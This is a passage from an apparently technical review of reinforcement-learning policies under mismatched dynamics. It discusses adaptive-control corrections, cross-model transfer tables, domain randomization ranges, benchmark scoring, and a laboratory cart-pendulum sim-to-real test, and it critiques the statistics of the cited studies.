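The errors count only flights that didn't crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were. (The crash rates are said to come from 20 flights, but 12% of 20 isn't a whole number, so there were probably more.) RAPO lost almost no accuracy in the training conditions, so caution didn't have to reduce accuracy much here. EPOpt had the largest error in those conditions.

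### Correcting the machine instead of the policy

The opposite remedy leaves the nominal policy alone and adds a fast controller that makes the real machine respond like the nominal one. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, write the nominal dynamics as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u,

and the real ones as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·Λ(x)·u + d(t, x).

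Here Λ is an unknown change in how strongly the commands act, and d collects every other difference, such as extra weight, missing friction or wind. The added controller predicts the next state with the nominal equations and treats the difference between the prediction and the measured state as a disturbance. It then adjusts the policy's command to cancel that disturbance. In the cart-pole test, the controller updated its disturbance estimate every 2 milliseconds.

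Suppose the motor has half its nominal strength and the policy commands a push of 10. The machine responds as if the push were 5, so the controller raises the command until it settles at 20, which produces the push of 10 that the policy commanded. This has the same effect as multiplying the policy's output by b₀/b, but doesn't require measuring b.

Cheng and colleagues added the controller to a policy trained to swing up and balance the pole on one nominal cart-pole, with a 0.5 kg cart and a 0.6 m pole. The corrected policy succeeded consistently with a 3 kg cart and with a 0.2 m pole. On a simulated quadrotor, the corrected flight paths stayed close to the ideal when two propellers lost up to half their efficiency, and when mass and inertia were two to five times nominal.

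Sideways wind was harder to handle, and the paths remained well short of ideal even though the correction helped. A controller can directly cancel only matched disturbances, which act in the same direction as its commands. A quadrotor's propellers push along its vertical axis, so the drone has to tilt before it can push back against wind from the side. A hopping robot would have a similar problem in flight, when no joint torque can change the path of its centre of mass. Neither of Cheng and colleagues' test systems makes or breaks contact with the ground.

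*MRAC-RL* (Guha and Annaswamy, 2020) uses model-reference adaptive control (MRAC) to separate the policy from the real machine. The policy controls only a simulation of the nominal model, which runs alongside the machine. An inner controller drives the machine to follow the simulated states, adjusting its own gains according to the tracking error.

One illustration of the method is a pendulum that has to hold a randomly chosen angle, which is a stricter test of the parameters than balancing upright. Holding a pendulum upright takes no torque, whatever its mass. Holding it at 30 degrees from upright takes a torque of half of mgl, which is 5 N·m for a 1 kg, 1 m pendulum with g = 10. If the real pendulum weighs 1.2 kg, the torque required is 6 N·m, and a policy that has learned to supply 5 N·m can't hold it there.

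Guha and Annaswamy prove that, for certain linear and nonlinear systems, the difference between the real and simulated states shrinks to zero. The proof requires the real system's equations to have the same form as the nominal model's. Their coefficients can be unknown, but the signs must be known. The simulated commands must also stay bounded, as must the simulated states in the linear case and the real states in the nonlinear case. The guarantee therefore covers wrong parameter values but not a missing term. It also applies only in the long run, and an unstable robot could fall before the gains have adjusted. Cheng and colleagues' method can handle missing terms as part of d, but they tested it only in simulation and gave no proof for its combination with a learned policy.

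Both methods need full-state measurements and nominal equations that the controller can evaluate while the machine runs. They also need motors with spare power. A quadrotor five times as heavy needs five times the thrust to hover, and no correction can keep it in the air if the propellers can't produce that much.

Even a perfect correction only reproduces nominal behaviour. In the earlier example of a walking robot, the nominal policy scored 1,000 on the 10 kg robot and 1,050 on the 8 kg one, but the best possible score on the 8 kg robot was 1,300. Making the lighter robot move exactly like the heavier one would lower its score to about 1,000 and increase the regret from 250 to about 300.

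The need for spare power also affects the choice of nominal model. If the nominal motor is weaker than the real one, the correction only has to reduce the commands, which is always possible. If the nominal motor is stronger, the correction has to increase them and may reach the real motor's limit. An engineer who plans to add such a controller should therefore underestimate the motor's strength in the nominal model, although the policy will then never use the real motor's full strength.

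## Atari games and simulated robots: is the test model always the best one to train on?

When researchers estimate regret by training a new policy on the shifted system, they assume that the best model to train on is the one the policy will run on. They can test this assumption with a crossed design, in which they train one policy on each of several models, test every policy on every model, and put the returns in a table.

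### How to read a crossed table

Each row of the table is a parameter sweep of one policy across the test models. Each column compares all the policies on one test model, so J\*(θ) is the same for every entry in the column and the differences between entries are differences in regret. The diagonal holds the returns of the home policies, which are tested on the model they trained on.

If training always found the best policy, no entry in a column could be higher than the diagonal entry, where the policy was trained on the test model. A higher entry means that training on the test model did not find the best policy, unless the difference is measurement noise.

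The table is often asymmetric. For example, in the scalar system with no penalty on actions, a policy designed for a motor of strength 1 still stabilises one of strength 0.5, but a policy designed for strength 0.5 fails to stabilise a motor of strength 1. Strength 1 is therefore the better nominal value of the two, even though the gap between the models is the same in both directions.

The models can also differ in more than a parameter value. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) uses the same layout, with a row and a column for each simulation program.

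### Twenty policies in twenty winds

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, published tables of 20 policies and 20 models for three simulated tasks. In Ant-wind, a four-legged robot walks in a wind of fixed strength, and the wind direction shifts by 18 degrees from one model to the next. In Swimmer, a three-link robot swims in a current whose direction shifts between models in the same way. In Spaceship, a charged ship must reach a door while two fixed electric charges deflect it, and the charges differ between models. The researchers trained each policy with PPO for 3 million steps.

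Four rows and columns of the Ant-wind table show how uneven the results are:

| | Wind 1 | Wind 5 | Wind 12 | Wind 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | **598** | 291 | −136 | 168 |
| Policy 5 | 935 | **853** | −236 | 248 |
| Policy 12 | 266 | 214 | **235** | 151 |
| Policy 16 | 671 | 189 | 20 | **600** |

In wind 1, policy 5 beat the home policy by more than 300 points, but policy 1 did badly in wind 5. Policy 12 earned a modest return in every wind, including those where most other policies earned almost nothing.

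The averages below are calculated from the full tables:

| | Ant-wind | Swimmer | Spaceship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the diagonal | 422 | 97 | 0.70 |
| Average off the diagonal | 241 | 96 | 0.65 |
| Average of the highest return in each column | 591 | 123 | 0.96 |
| Highest average of any single policy | 418 | 123 | 0.89 |
| Columns in which the home policy did best | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

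In Ant-wind, policies scored much higher on average in the wind they were trained in than in other winds, but the policy trained in a given wind was the best one there in only a quarter of the winds. Policy 5 averaged 418 across all the winds, almost as much as the 20 policies averaged in their own training winds, but it scored −264 in wind 11. Policy 11 averaged only 260 but never scored below 84. The best nominal wind to train in therefore depends on whether the engineer cares about the average or the worst case.

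In the Swimmer table, by contrast, policy 8 had the highest return in 18 of the 20 columns, though its returns ranged from 214 down to 25. The other policies did no better in the unfavourable currents, so most of this drop probably comes from the task becoming harder. In Spaceship, where the highest possible score is about 1, policy 10 scored at least 0.83 on every model. Three other policies scored zero on every model, including the one each was trained on.

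Raileanu and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on any one of these models generalises poorly to the others. The Ant-wind results fit this conclusion, but policy 8 in Swimmer and policy 10 in Spaceship are clear exceptions.

The tables don't show whether a policy did well because of its nominal model or because of a lucky training run. Raileanu and colleagues trained five policies per model, but each row shows only one. If wind 5 were an especially good wind to train in, winds 4 and 6 should be good too, since they differ from it by only 18 degrees. Policy 6 averaged 387, but policy 4 averaged 150. Individual entries also look noisy. Policy 9 scored 238 in wind 8, 11 in its own wind and 223 in wind 10, so noise may explain some of the cases in which a policy trained in the test wind scored lower than one trained elsewhere.

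### A hundred values of each constant

In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2024) tested policies on models other than the ones they were trained on, at a much larger scale. They varied three constants in each of four simulated systems, one at a time, over 100 values from a tenth of the default to ten times the default. They compared policies trained and tested at the same value with small sets of policies, using whichever policy in the set did best at each test value. Scores run from 0 to 1.

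| System and constant | 100 home policies | 15 policies trained at random values | 15 policies chosen with full knowledge of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Two-legged walker, gravity | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, mass | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Cart-pole, pole length | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole, cart mass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

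On HalfCheetah, the home policies were far from the best available. Two policies trained at values chosen by Cho and colleagues' method were enough to match all 100 home policies across the range of gravity. When the cart's mass varied, the home policies beat 15 policies trained at random values, and the method needed 18 policies on average to match them.

The choice of nominal value also mattered more for some constants than for others. On the two-legged walker, policies transferred about equally well between all levels of friction, but transfer between levels of gravity varied widely. In a traffic-light task, policies trained in light traffic transferred poorly to heavy traffic.

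This comparison gives the small sets an advantage because, at each test value, a set of 15 gets 15 attempts and keeps the best, while home training gets one. Cho and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as unreliable in training, so repeated attempts should help a great deal. A fairer test would train 15 policies at the test value from different random seeds and keep the best. Without that test, the HalfCheetah results show that a single run on the test model is often poor, but they don't show that a different model is better to train on.

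### Clean and noisy games

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) claims that training on a model other than the test model can be better. The name comes from tennis, where practice in a calm indoor hall might prepare a player for a windy outdoor match better than practice in the wind.

They built 60 variants of three Atari games: 33 of PacMan, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. The games are small grid versions written from scratch, which made it possible to list every state and calculate the probability of every transition. By their breakdown, 36 of the variants have added noise. If T(s′|s, a) is the clean game's probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and |S| is the number of states, the noisy game uses

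T_δ(s′|s, a) = (|S|·T(s′|s, a) + δ(s′)) / (|S| + Σδ).

Each δ(s′) is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The noise allows transitions that were impossible in the clean game. The formula can produce negative probabilities, and Bono and colleagues don't explain how they handled them. If negative values are set to zero and the widths are standard deviations, about 4% of moves at low noise and 17% at high noise lead to a state picked almost at random from the whole game.

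For each noisy game, one agent trained in the noisy game and another in the clean game, and both were tested in the noisy game. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two classical algorithms that keep a table of the estimated return of every action in every state. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 500 agents.

The agent trained without noise often outperformed the one trained on the test model. It did so on the largest PacMan grid with both algorithms, both noise levels and two ways of exploring. On Pong and Breakout it did as well or better. Bono and colleagues mention "several cases" but don't count the wins among the 60 variants, and they show the sizes of the gaps only as curves. Most of the differences have p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents on each side even a very small difference can reach that level.

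Some variants changed the opponent's behaviour instead of adding noise. Agents that trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents that trained against the teleporting ones. In Pong, training against a paddle that tends to follow the ball gave better results against a randomly moving paddle, by a smaller margin. (The main text of the paper swaps the two paddles, but the figure caption has them in this order.)

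### Shared experience or easier learning

Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to what the agents explored. They sorted state-action pairs into those both agents had tried, those only the clean-trained agent had tried, and those only the noisy-trained agent had tried. Almost all pairs were in the first group when the clean-trained agent did better, but many more were in the other two groups when it did worse.

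They also report correlations between this difference in exploration and the reward gap, of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. But they define the gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the other agent's, so a positive correlation would mean that the clean-trained agent does better relative to the other when their exploration differs more. This contradicts the group comparison, so the sign of the gap is probably reversed somewhere.

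Similar exploration can explain why the clean-trained agent does no worse than the noisy-trained agent in the noisy game. It has already tried the actions that matter there and has an estimate for each. But the noisy-trained agent has tried them too, and in the game used for testing, so something else must make its estimates worse.

The most likely cause is that the noisy game is harder to learn. Random jumps barely affect which action is best, because they are about equally likely after every action and lead on average to equally good states. If a jump happens with probability ρ, the noisy game's best policy is very nearly the best policy for a noise-free game with a discount factor of γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ and a small constant bonus at every step. At high noise, this lowers the discount factor from the 0.9 used in training to about 0.75. The two agents therefore have to learn similar policies,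 but the one trained on the noisy game learns from much noisier data.

In a made-up example, one move leads to a position worth 100 and another to a position worth 90. In the clean game, trying each move once is enough to find the better one. In the noisy game, each move has a 10% chance of a jump to a position worth either −200 or 500, with equal odds. The first move is still better by 9 points on average, but its outcomes have a standard deviation of about 112. An agent would need to try each move about 1,200 times for the difference to be twice its standard error.

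More episodes alone might not help. Bono and colleagues stress that the gap lasted until the curves levelled off at 1,000 episodes, which seems to count against a shortage of training. But the noisy-trained agent's curve can level off well below the best possible return because the step size is fixed. Each update moves an estimate 5% of the way towards the latest outcome, so the estimate is never more precise than an average of about 39 outcomes, however long training continues. A step size that shrinks over time would remove this limit.

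The appendix reports the same effect after 10,000 episodes with DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table. This makes it less likely that the tabular algorithms alone are responsible, but DQN also learns from noisy outcomes. Bono and colleagues don't report how far both agents fell short of the best policy for each noisy game, though they could have computed that policy exactly from the transition probabilities they had already calculated.

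### From added noise to changed constants

Bono and colleagues consider their result particularly relevant to robotics and suggest training robots in simplified settings. In physical control, though, the shift is usually a change in a fixed parameter. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), for example, represents the mismatch between training and deployment by parameters such as mass, friction, damping, actuator strength and latency. A heavy pole responds to a push as predictably as a light one, so training on it doesn't make the data noisier. The argument from noise applies only where real conditions add randomness, such as gusts of wind.

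A constant can still make learning harder in other ways. A weak motor may leave a robot unable to stand up early in training, so it rarely succeeds. An engineer could then train the policy with a stronger motor and test it on the weak one, but this can only work if the best policies for the two motors are similar. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) notes that continuous parameters, such as gravity and string length in a ball-and-cup task, usually change the motion gradually, so robust policies often transfer across ranges. But the hopper policies trained at single masses failed after small changes, so gradual changes in the dynamics don't guarantee that a policy will transfer.

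Recent studies of physical parameters tend to train in one region and test at values further out, which fills in one row of the table. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) did this on a cart-pole task and found little difference between three training methods when the mass of the cart or pole changed, but clearer differences when gravity changed. A single row can show which changes a policy tolerates, but not whether training at another value would have been better.

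*Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation* (2018) compared two nominal masses on a physical robot that had to move a 0.34 kg cylinder along a spiral path without gripping it. The researchers trained one policy at 0.34 kg, one at 0.4 kg, and one at 0.4 kg with random noise added to the model during training.

| Training | Average error in simulation | Average error on the robot |
|---|---|---|
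| Correct mass | 2.1 cm | 2.33 cm |
| Wrong mass | 2.65 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Wrong mass with added noise | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

Training at the correct mass gave the smallest error, and the policy trained at the wrong mass sometimes lost the cylinder. Each figure averages ten runs, and the experiment did not include a heavier cylinder to test the reverse case. Noise in training removed most of the error due to the wrong mass, the opposite of its effect in the Atari games. In the games, the agent trained with noise already had the right model and gained nothing from a wider range of experience. Here the nominal mass was wrong, and the noise exposed the policy to motions that the nominal model alone would not have produced.

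## Eighteen simulated tasks, from one model to a wide range

For the robot that moved a cylinder, adding random noise during training removed most of the error caused by a wrong nominal mass. That experiment tried only one amount of noise, so it doesn't show how much variation is best. In *Rethinking the Suitability of RL Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 18 simulated control tasks, using a single nominal model and four increasingly wide ranges of models.

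The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection in which the highest possible return is 1,000. They include balancing a cart-pole, swinging up a pendulum, making a two-legged walker stand or run, catching a ball in a cup, and spinning a hinged object with a robotic finger. The researchers used three learning algorithms:

- PPO learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced.
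- SAC also reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy.
- TD-MPC2 learns a model that predicts the results of actions, then uses it to plan ahead.

### Five training settings and two test sets

In the randomized settings, the simulator multiplies the nominal mass, link length, joint damping, motor strength and friction by random factors. The table gives the ranges for three of these parameters.

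| Training | Mass | Length | Damping | Covers near-nominal tests | Covers shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.95–1.05 | 0.7–1.5 | yes | no |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.6–1.7 | yes | partly |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.5–2 | yes | yes |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.3–3 | yes | yes |

Every policy is tested on the same two sets of 15 models. The near-nominal set uses the same ranges as narrow training. The shifted set has the same outer limits as broad training but leaves out the region around the nominal model, so its masses lie between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30, and its lengths between 0.85 and 0.95 or between 1.05 and 1.15.

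"Partly" overstates how much the moderate range covers. It includes a third of the shifted masses and half of the shifted lengths, but a test model lies inside the training range only if all five of its parameters do. If the researchers drew the parameters evenly and independently, about one shifted model in 84 would lie inside, so probably none of the 15 does.

### Wider ranges did not keep helping

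On the near-nominal models, training with narrow randomization often gave higher returns than training on the nominal model alone, and widening the range further sometimes reduced the gain. This comparison favours narrow randomization, because the test models come from the range it trained on, while nearly all of them differ from the single model used in nominal training.

More surprisingly, broad and extensive training cover all the shifted models, yet neither consistently did better on them than narrow or moderate training. On the finger-spinning task, narrow training gave high returns with all three algorithms, although every shifted model was outside the training range. Training may therefore need some variation without having to include the particular models the policy will face. Similarly, the hopper trained with varied friction, damping and inertia learned to tolerate different masses.

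No algorithm consistently benefited more from randomization than the others. Randomization helped SAC a great deal on two of the walker tasks, but wider ranges lowered returns for several combinations of algorithm and task.

Hamed and colleagues also compared training times. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often produced a good policy sooner because it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel. The other two ran one simulation, as in their standard setups, so the comparison reflects how the algorithms are commonly run rather than how they compare on equal hardware settings.

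### Coverage against difficulty

Their explanation is a trade-off. A wider range exposes the policy to more kinds of dynamics, but it also makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience of any particular region. A calculation from the published ranges shows how quickly experience thins out when five parameters vary independently:

| Training range | Training models in the near-nominal region | Training models in the shifted region |
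|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Under extensive training, only about one model in 600 has all five parameters near nominal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it. The percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because a policy can learn from neighbouring models and some parameters hardly matter in some tasks.

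A wide range can make a policy overly cautious, as well as giving it little experience of each model. A policy that can't tell which model it is running on has to use the same behaviour on all of them. In the scalar system, a gain low enough for the strongest motor was too low to correct errors quickly with the weakest, and more training would not have changed that. Packer and colleagues saw something similar in HalfCheetah's gait. Policies trained on wider ranges leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made the robot slower but apparently harder to knock over. Such caution also appears on a real walking robot.

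Longer training should help if the policy has too little experience, but if it is compromising between models, it needs a memory or a measurement of the parameters. Hamed and colleagues' transfer tests don't distinguish between these two explanations.

The wider ranges also shift the average training model. It has 10% more damping than nominal in the narrow setting but 65% more in the extensive one, where it is also 15% heavier. Part of the difference in results between these settings may therefore come from this shift, which an engineer could also produce by choosing different nominal values.

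The best width differs between machines as well. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared narrow, middle and wide ranges for a walking humanoid. The errors in forward speed were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.27 m/s, respectively. The middle range had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted it beforehand to balance robustness and accuracy.

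*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends using system identification to reduce uncertainty, then randomizing over the remaining uncertainty with plausible combinations of parameters. Under this rule, the right width for the randomization range depends on how well the engineer has measured the machine. Using the same four widths for 18 simulated tasks can't test the rule, because a simulated robot has no measurement error for the width to match.

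### The best training run and the typical one

For the transfer tests, Hamed and colleagues used the best-performing run among the training seeds, but they don't say how they ranked the runs. For their learning curves, which show six seeds per setting, they ranked runs by total return over all of training.

Reporting only the best run can change which setting looks better. Suppose two settings both average 700 on the shifted models, but the standard deviation between seeds is 50 for one and 200 for the other. If the researchers chose the best of six runs by test return, the chosen runs would average about 763 and 953. The less reliable setting would look far better, although an engineer who trained only one policy would do equally well on average with either. Choosing by training return would weaken this effect by an amount that depends on how well training return predicts test return.

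Picking the best run may also bias the comparison against wide ranges. Packer and colleagues found that varying the parameters made training more consistent in most cases. If the same is true here, nominal training varies more between seeds and so benefits more from this selection.

The published results have other limits:

- The box plots show the spread across the 15 test models, with 10 episodes on each. They contain no information about the spread between training runs.
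- All policies faced the same 15 models, so a model-by-model comparison would have been more precise. The plots don't identify which return belongs to which model.
- With 18 tasks, three algorithms, four randomized settings and two test sets, there are 432 comparisons with nominal training. Hamed and colleagues give no count of wins, and some differences would favour randomization by chance.
- Training and testing used the same simulator. The shifts are therefore errors in parameter values, and no test includes a structural mismatch. Hamed and colleagues propose tests in another simulator and on real robots as next steps.

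(The supplement labels the randomized PPO runs "PPO32". If this means 32 parallel simulations instead of 2,048, those runs differ from the nominal ones in more than the range of models.)

*GzDRL* (2026) reports exact returns for a simpler comparison, but they are hard to interpret. A simulated quadrotor learned to balance an inverted pendulum, either with fixed parameters or with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged 440 and the policy trained with variation averaged 643. But the fixed-parameter policy had averaged 428 during training, so its return did not fall when the parameters changed. Training returns are an imperfect baseline because they include exploration and early mistakes. Even so, the other policy may have scored higher because its training run was luckier,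 not because it tolerated the changes better.

### The earlier pattern of default, random and extreme models

Packer and colleagues call their range of models around the default "random" and the values beyond it "extreme". The table gives PPO's success rates, averaged over five runs. In the first two columns, training and testing use the same models. The third is their composite score for tests outside the training conditions, the geometric mean of three success rates: training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

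| Task | Default | Random range | Outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mountain car | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| Acrobot | 87% | 73% | 65% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 97% | 95% | 39% |
| Hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 78% | 71% | 48% |

The averages fall steadily from left to right, but they combine quite different results. On the pendulum, PPO failed even at the default, so its score of zero outside training doesn't show how shifted dynamics affect it. A2C, another common algorithm, succeeded on the pendulum in every episode at the default and scored 90% outside training.

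The pendulum also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes. Combining EPOpt with PPO raised average success outside the training conditions from 48% to 59%, but the combination trained successfully on the pendulum and PPO alone did not. Without the pendulum, the averages are 58% for PPO alone and 60% with EPOpt. On the Hopper, EPOpt doubled the success rate to 21%, although its success rate at the default was only 59%.

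In the mountain car task, a car has to climb a hill within 110 steps. Motor force in the random range runs from half the default to five times the default, so most of the models in it have a stronger motor. Packer and colleagues suggest that the extreme range is easier still because it contains many light cars with strong motors, and policies trained on the default model did get higher rewards there. A policy can therefore look robust because the test models are easy. The same problem occurs when a policy's return rises on a lighter walking robot while its regret grows.

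Packer and colleagues (2018) found that policies trained on a range of models usually do better inside that range than beyond it. They also trained policies on the extreme range, but left them out of the three numbers that summarize their results. Hamed and colleagues (2026) did compare wider training ranges, and found that covering every expected model doesn't by itself ensure better transfer. The 2018 study has the clearer statistics, with exact success rates and the spread across repeated runs.

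### Test ranges and scores in RobustRLlib

In the RobustRLlib benchmark, Chen and colleagues averaged results over five training seeds and, for all but one method, tested the final policy from each run. This avoids the best-run problem, but the methods' rankings still depend on the test ranges and on how the benchmark converts returns into scores.

The benchmark divides shifts into four levels. On the Hopper, these change gravity, the robot's build or its motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. On a simulated reaching arm, the four motor strengths are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2 times nominal. These are ordered by their absolute difference from 1, so cutting motor strength to a tenth counts as a milder shift than doubling it, even though the cut is a tenfold change. In the scalar system with a very large penalty on actions, the weaker motor would have made the system unstable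 and the stronger one would not. An average over "level 4" tests therefore doesn't always describe the hardest models.

The same test can also fall within one policy's training range and outside another's. For the walking robots, randomized SAC trained on factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The mildest tests use 0.9 and 1.1, which are the limits of that range but were not part of a nominal-trained policy's training. The stronger tests are outside the training range of both policies. Randomized SAC did best under changed dynamics despite its small range, which agrees with the narrow-range results of Hamed and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues list only one range for these robots, so a wider one might have done better or worse.

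Test ranges affect comparisons between kinds of shift even more. Chen and colleagues found that changed dynamics did the most damage on both the Hopper and a robot arm that pushes an object. The test multiplied link masses by 0.81 to 1.17 on the Hopper and by 0.03 to 32 on the arm, where it also multiplied joint damping by up to 1,800. These ranges come from earlier robotics projects. It is unsurprising that changes that large did more damage than moderate sensor noise, and a narrower range could have changed the ranking.

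To combine tasks, the benchmark converts an average return R into

S = 100·(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min).

For most tasks, R_min comes from a random policy. R_max may be a published expert score, a threshold for solving the task, or the return of a policy trained on the nominal model. For the pushing arm, R_min is −146, and R_max is −24, the return of a PPO policy trained and tested on the nominal model. A policy with a return of −60 on a shifted arm then gets a score of about 70. If PPO had trained less well and reached only −40, the score would be about 81, even though the tested policy and the shifted arm were the same.

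For the Unitree G1, a simulated humanoid, a score of 100 is also the return of a PPO policy trained and tested on the nominal robot. A score of 80 on a shifted robot means 80% of that return. It doesn't measure regret, because the best possible return on the shifted robot may differ from PPO's nominal return. For the same reason, it is unclear why robust methods' lead over standard ones shrinks as the shifts get stronger. The robust policies may be losing their advantage, or the strongest shifts may lower the best return any policy can reach.

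A high score after a shift can also follow a large drop. Suppose one policy falls from 150 to 110, while the nominal-trained PPO policy falls from 100 to 95. The first policy still scores higher after the shift, but it keeps 73% of its nominal performance, compared with 95% for the PPO policy. Chen and colleagues measure robustness by the score after the shift for most tasks, but by the share of performance retained for a two-armed robot that acts on camera images and language instructions.

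The choice of comparison group has a similar effect. Three of the methods learn from recorded data and generate possible future states to train on. They score 9.8 points above the average of six standard algorithms. But all three build on the same standard algorithm, IQL, and they score only 2.5 points above it (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of the 9.8-point lead therefore comes from IQL being stronger than the other standard algorithms.

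## A pendulum on a laboratory bench: a simplified model against a detailed one

None of the tests on the 18 simulated tasks included a structural mismatch, but a real machine nearly always differs in structure from its model. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained one policy on a simplified model of a laboratory cart and pendulum and another on a detailed model, then ran both on the real equipment.

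### Two models of one cart

A motor drives the 0.94 kg cart along a short track, and a hinge joins the cart to a 0.23 kg pendulum about 66 cm long. The policy receives the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. It sets the motor's voltage between −10 and 10 volts.

The detailed model includes viscous damping, a resistance that grows with speed, on the cart and the hinge. It includes the motor's inertia and treats the pendulum as a solid rod. The linear model leaves out the damping and the motor's inertia, treats the pendulum as a point mass at its centre, and replaces sines and cosines with straight-line approximations that are accurate near the upright position.

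However, the linear model isn't entirely free of drag. A spinning motor generates a voltage, the back-EMF, that opposes the one driving it and slows the cart, and the linear model keeps this effect. The table shows how far apart the two models are near the upright position, calculated from the published parameter values. (The detailed column uses the equations as Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, restate them, because the 2025 version contains misprints.)

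| | Linear model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Drag on the cart, in newtons per m/s | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Cart, pendulum and motor inertia, as a mass | 1.17 kg | 1.30 kg |
| Angular acceleration per volt, in rad/s² | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Angular acceleration per radian of tilt, in rad/s² | 37 | 26 |

Each volt turns the pendulum 1.6 times as hard in the linear model as in the detailed one, but the pendulum also falls faster. These errors partly cancel, so when the cart is momentarily still, the voltage needed to stop a tilted pendulum from falling further is only about 10% lower in the linear model.

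Leaving out damping and motor inertia is an error in parameter values, since setting both to zero in the detailed model would have the same effect. The point-mass pendulum and the linear approximations change the form of the equations. The linear approximations probably matter least, because the sine differs from its linear approximation by less than 1% at 0.2 radians, the largest tilt allowed in training.

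### Training and simulated tests

Both policies use the same small neural network, with two hidden layers of 36 and 10 units. Xu and Tran trained them with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. The procedure was the same for both models:

1. Start each episode with the pendulum nearly upright and the cart near the centre of the track.
2. Give one point for every 0.01-second step in which the cart stays within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) of upright.
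3. Stop training when the policy lasts 1,950 steps, or 19.5 seconds.
4. Remove the random variation that the policy used to explore, so that the same measurements always give the same voltage.

In simulation, each policy balanced the pendulum on the model it was trained on, and the policy trained on the detailed model settled it faster. The policy trained on the linear model also balanced the pendulum on the detailed model. Its path there looked much like its path on the linear model, which Xu and Tran took as a sign that the linear model should be a good approximation.

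However, the cart moved slightly further on the detailed model and passed the 0.2-metre limit, which would have ended the episode under the training rules. A difference that looks small in a plot of the motion would therefore have counted as a failure in a test that recorded returns.

### Five runs each on the bench

For each run on the real equipment, the researchers placed the cart near the centre of the track and slowly raised the pendulum to upright. The linear-trained policy had these results, although nobody disturbed the pendulum:

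| Run | Result with the linear-trained policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pendulum fell within 5 seconds |
| 2 | Cart left the track after about 4 seconds |
| 3 and 4 | Pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, with constant shaking |
| 5 | Pendulum stayed up for almost 30 seconds, then the cart ran off the track |

The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the pendulum in all five of its runs and recovered when the researchers' taps tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. Training episodes ended at 11.5 degrees, so the policy recovered from angles outside its training range. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from anticlockwise ones, although the equations are symmetric in the two directions.

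If the two policies were equally reliable, a split of three failures to none would still occur about one time in six. The shaking in runs 3 and 4 makes chance a less likely explanation. But Xu and Tran tested only one policy per model on the bench, and repeated bench runs of one policy can't show how much results vary between training runs. Pinto and colleagues found large differences between hopper policies they trained the same way from different random seeds. Xu and Tran also tuned the learning rate separately for each model, and their reward, like Gymnasium's, doesn't distinguish a steady pendulum from a wobbling one. One policy could therefore have had a larger margin for error than the other for reasons unrelated to the model.

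Pure luck is a less likely explanation because at least one other policy trained on a detailed model had already worked on hardware, with the same kind of pendulum at the same university. *A Hybrid Approach for Reinforcement Learning Using Virtual Policy Gradient* (Bates, 2021) used a model with friction and motor dynamics and a network with one hidden layer. Bates's thesis, *Virtual Reinforcement Learning for Balancing an Inverted Pendulum in Real Time*, reports that policies trained in simulation balanced the real pendulum and tolerated sensor noise and model errors.

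### Why suspicion fell on the cart's damping

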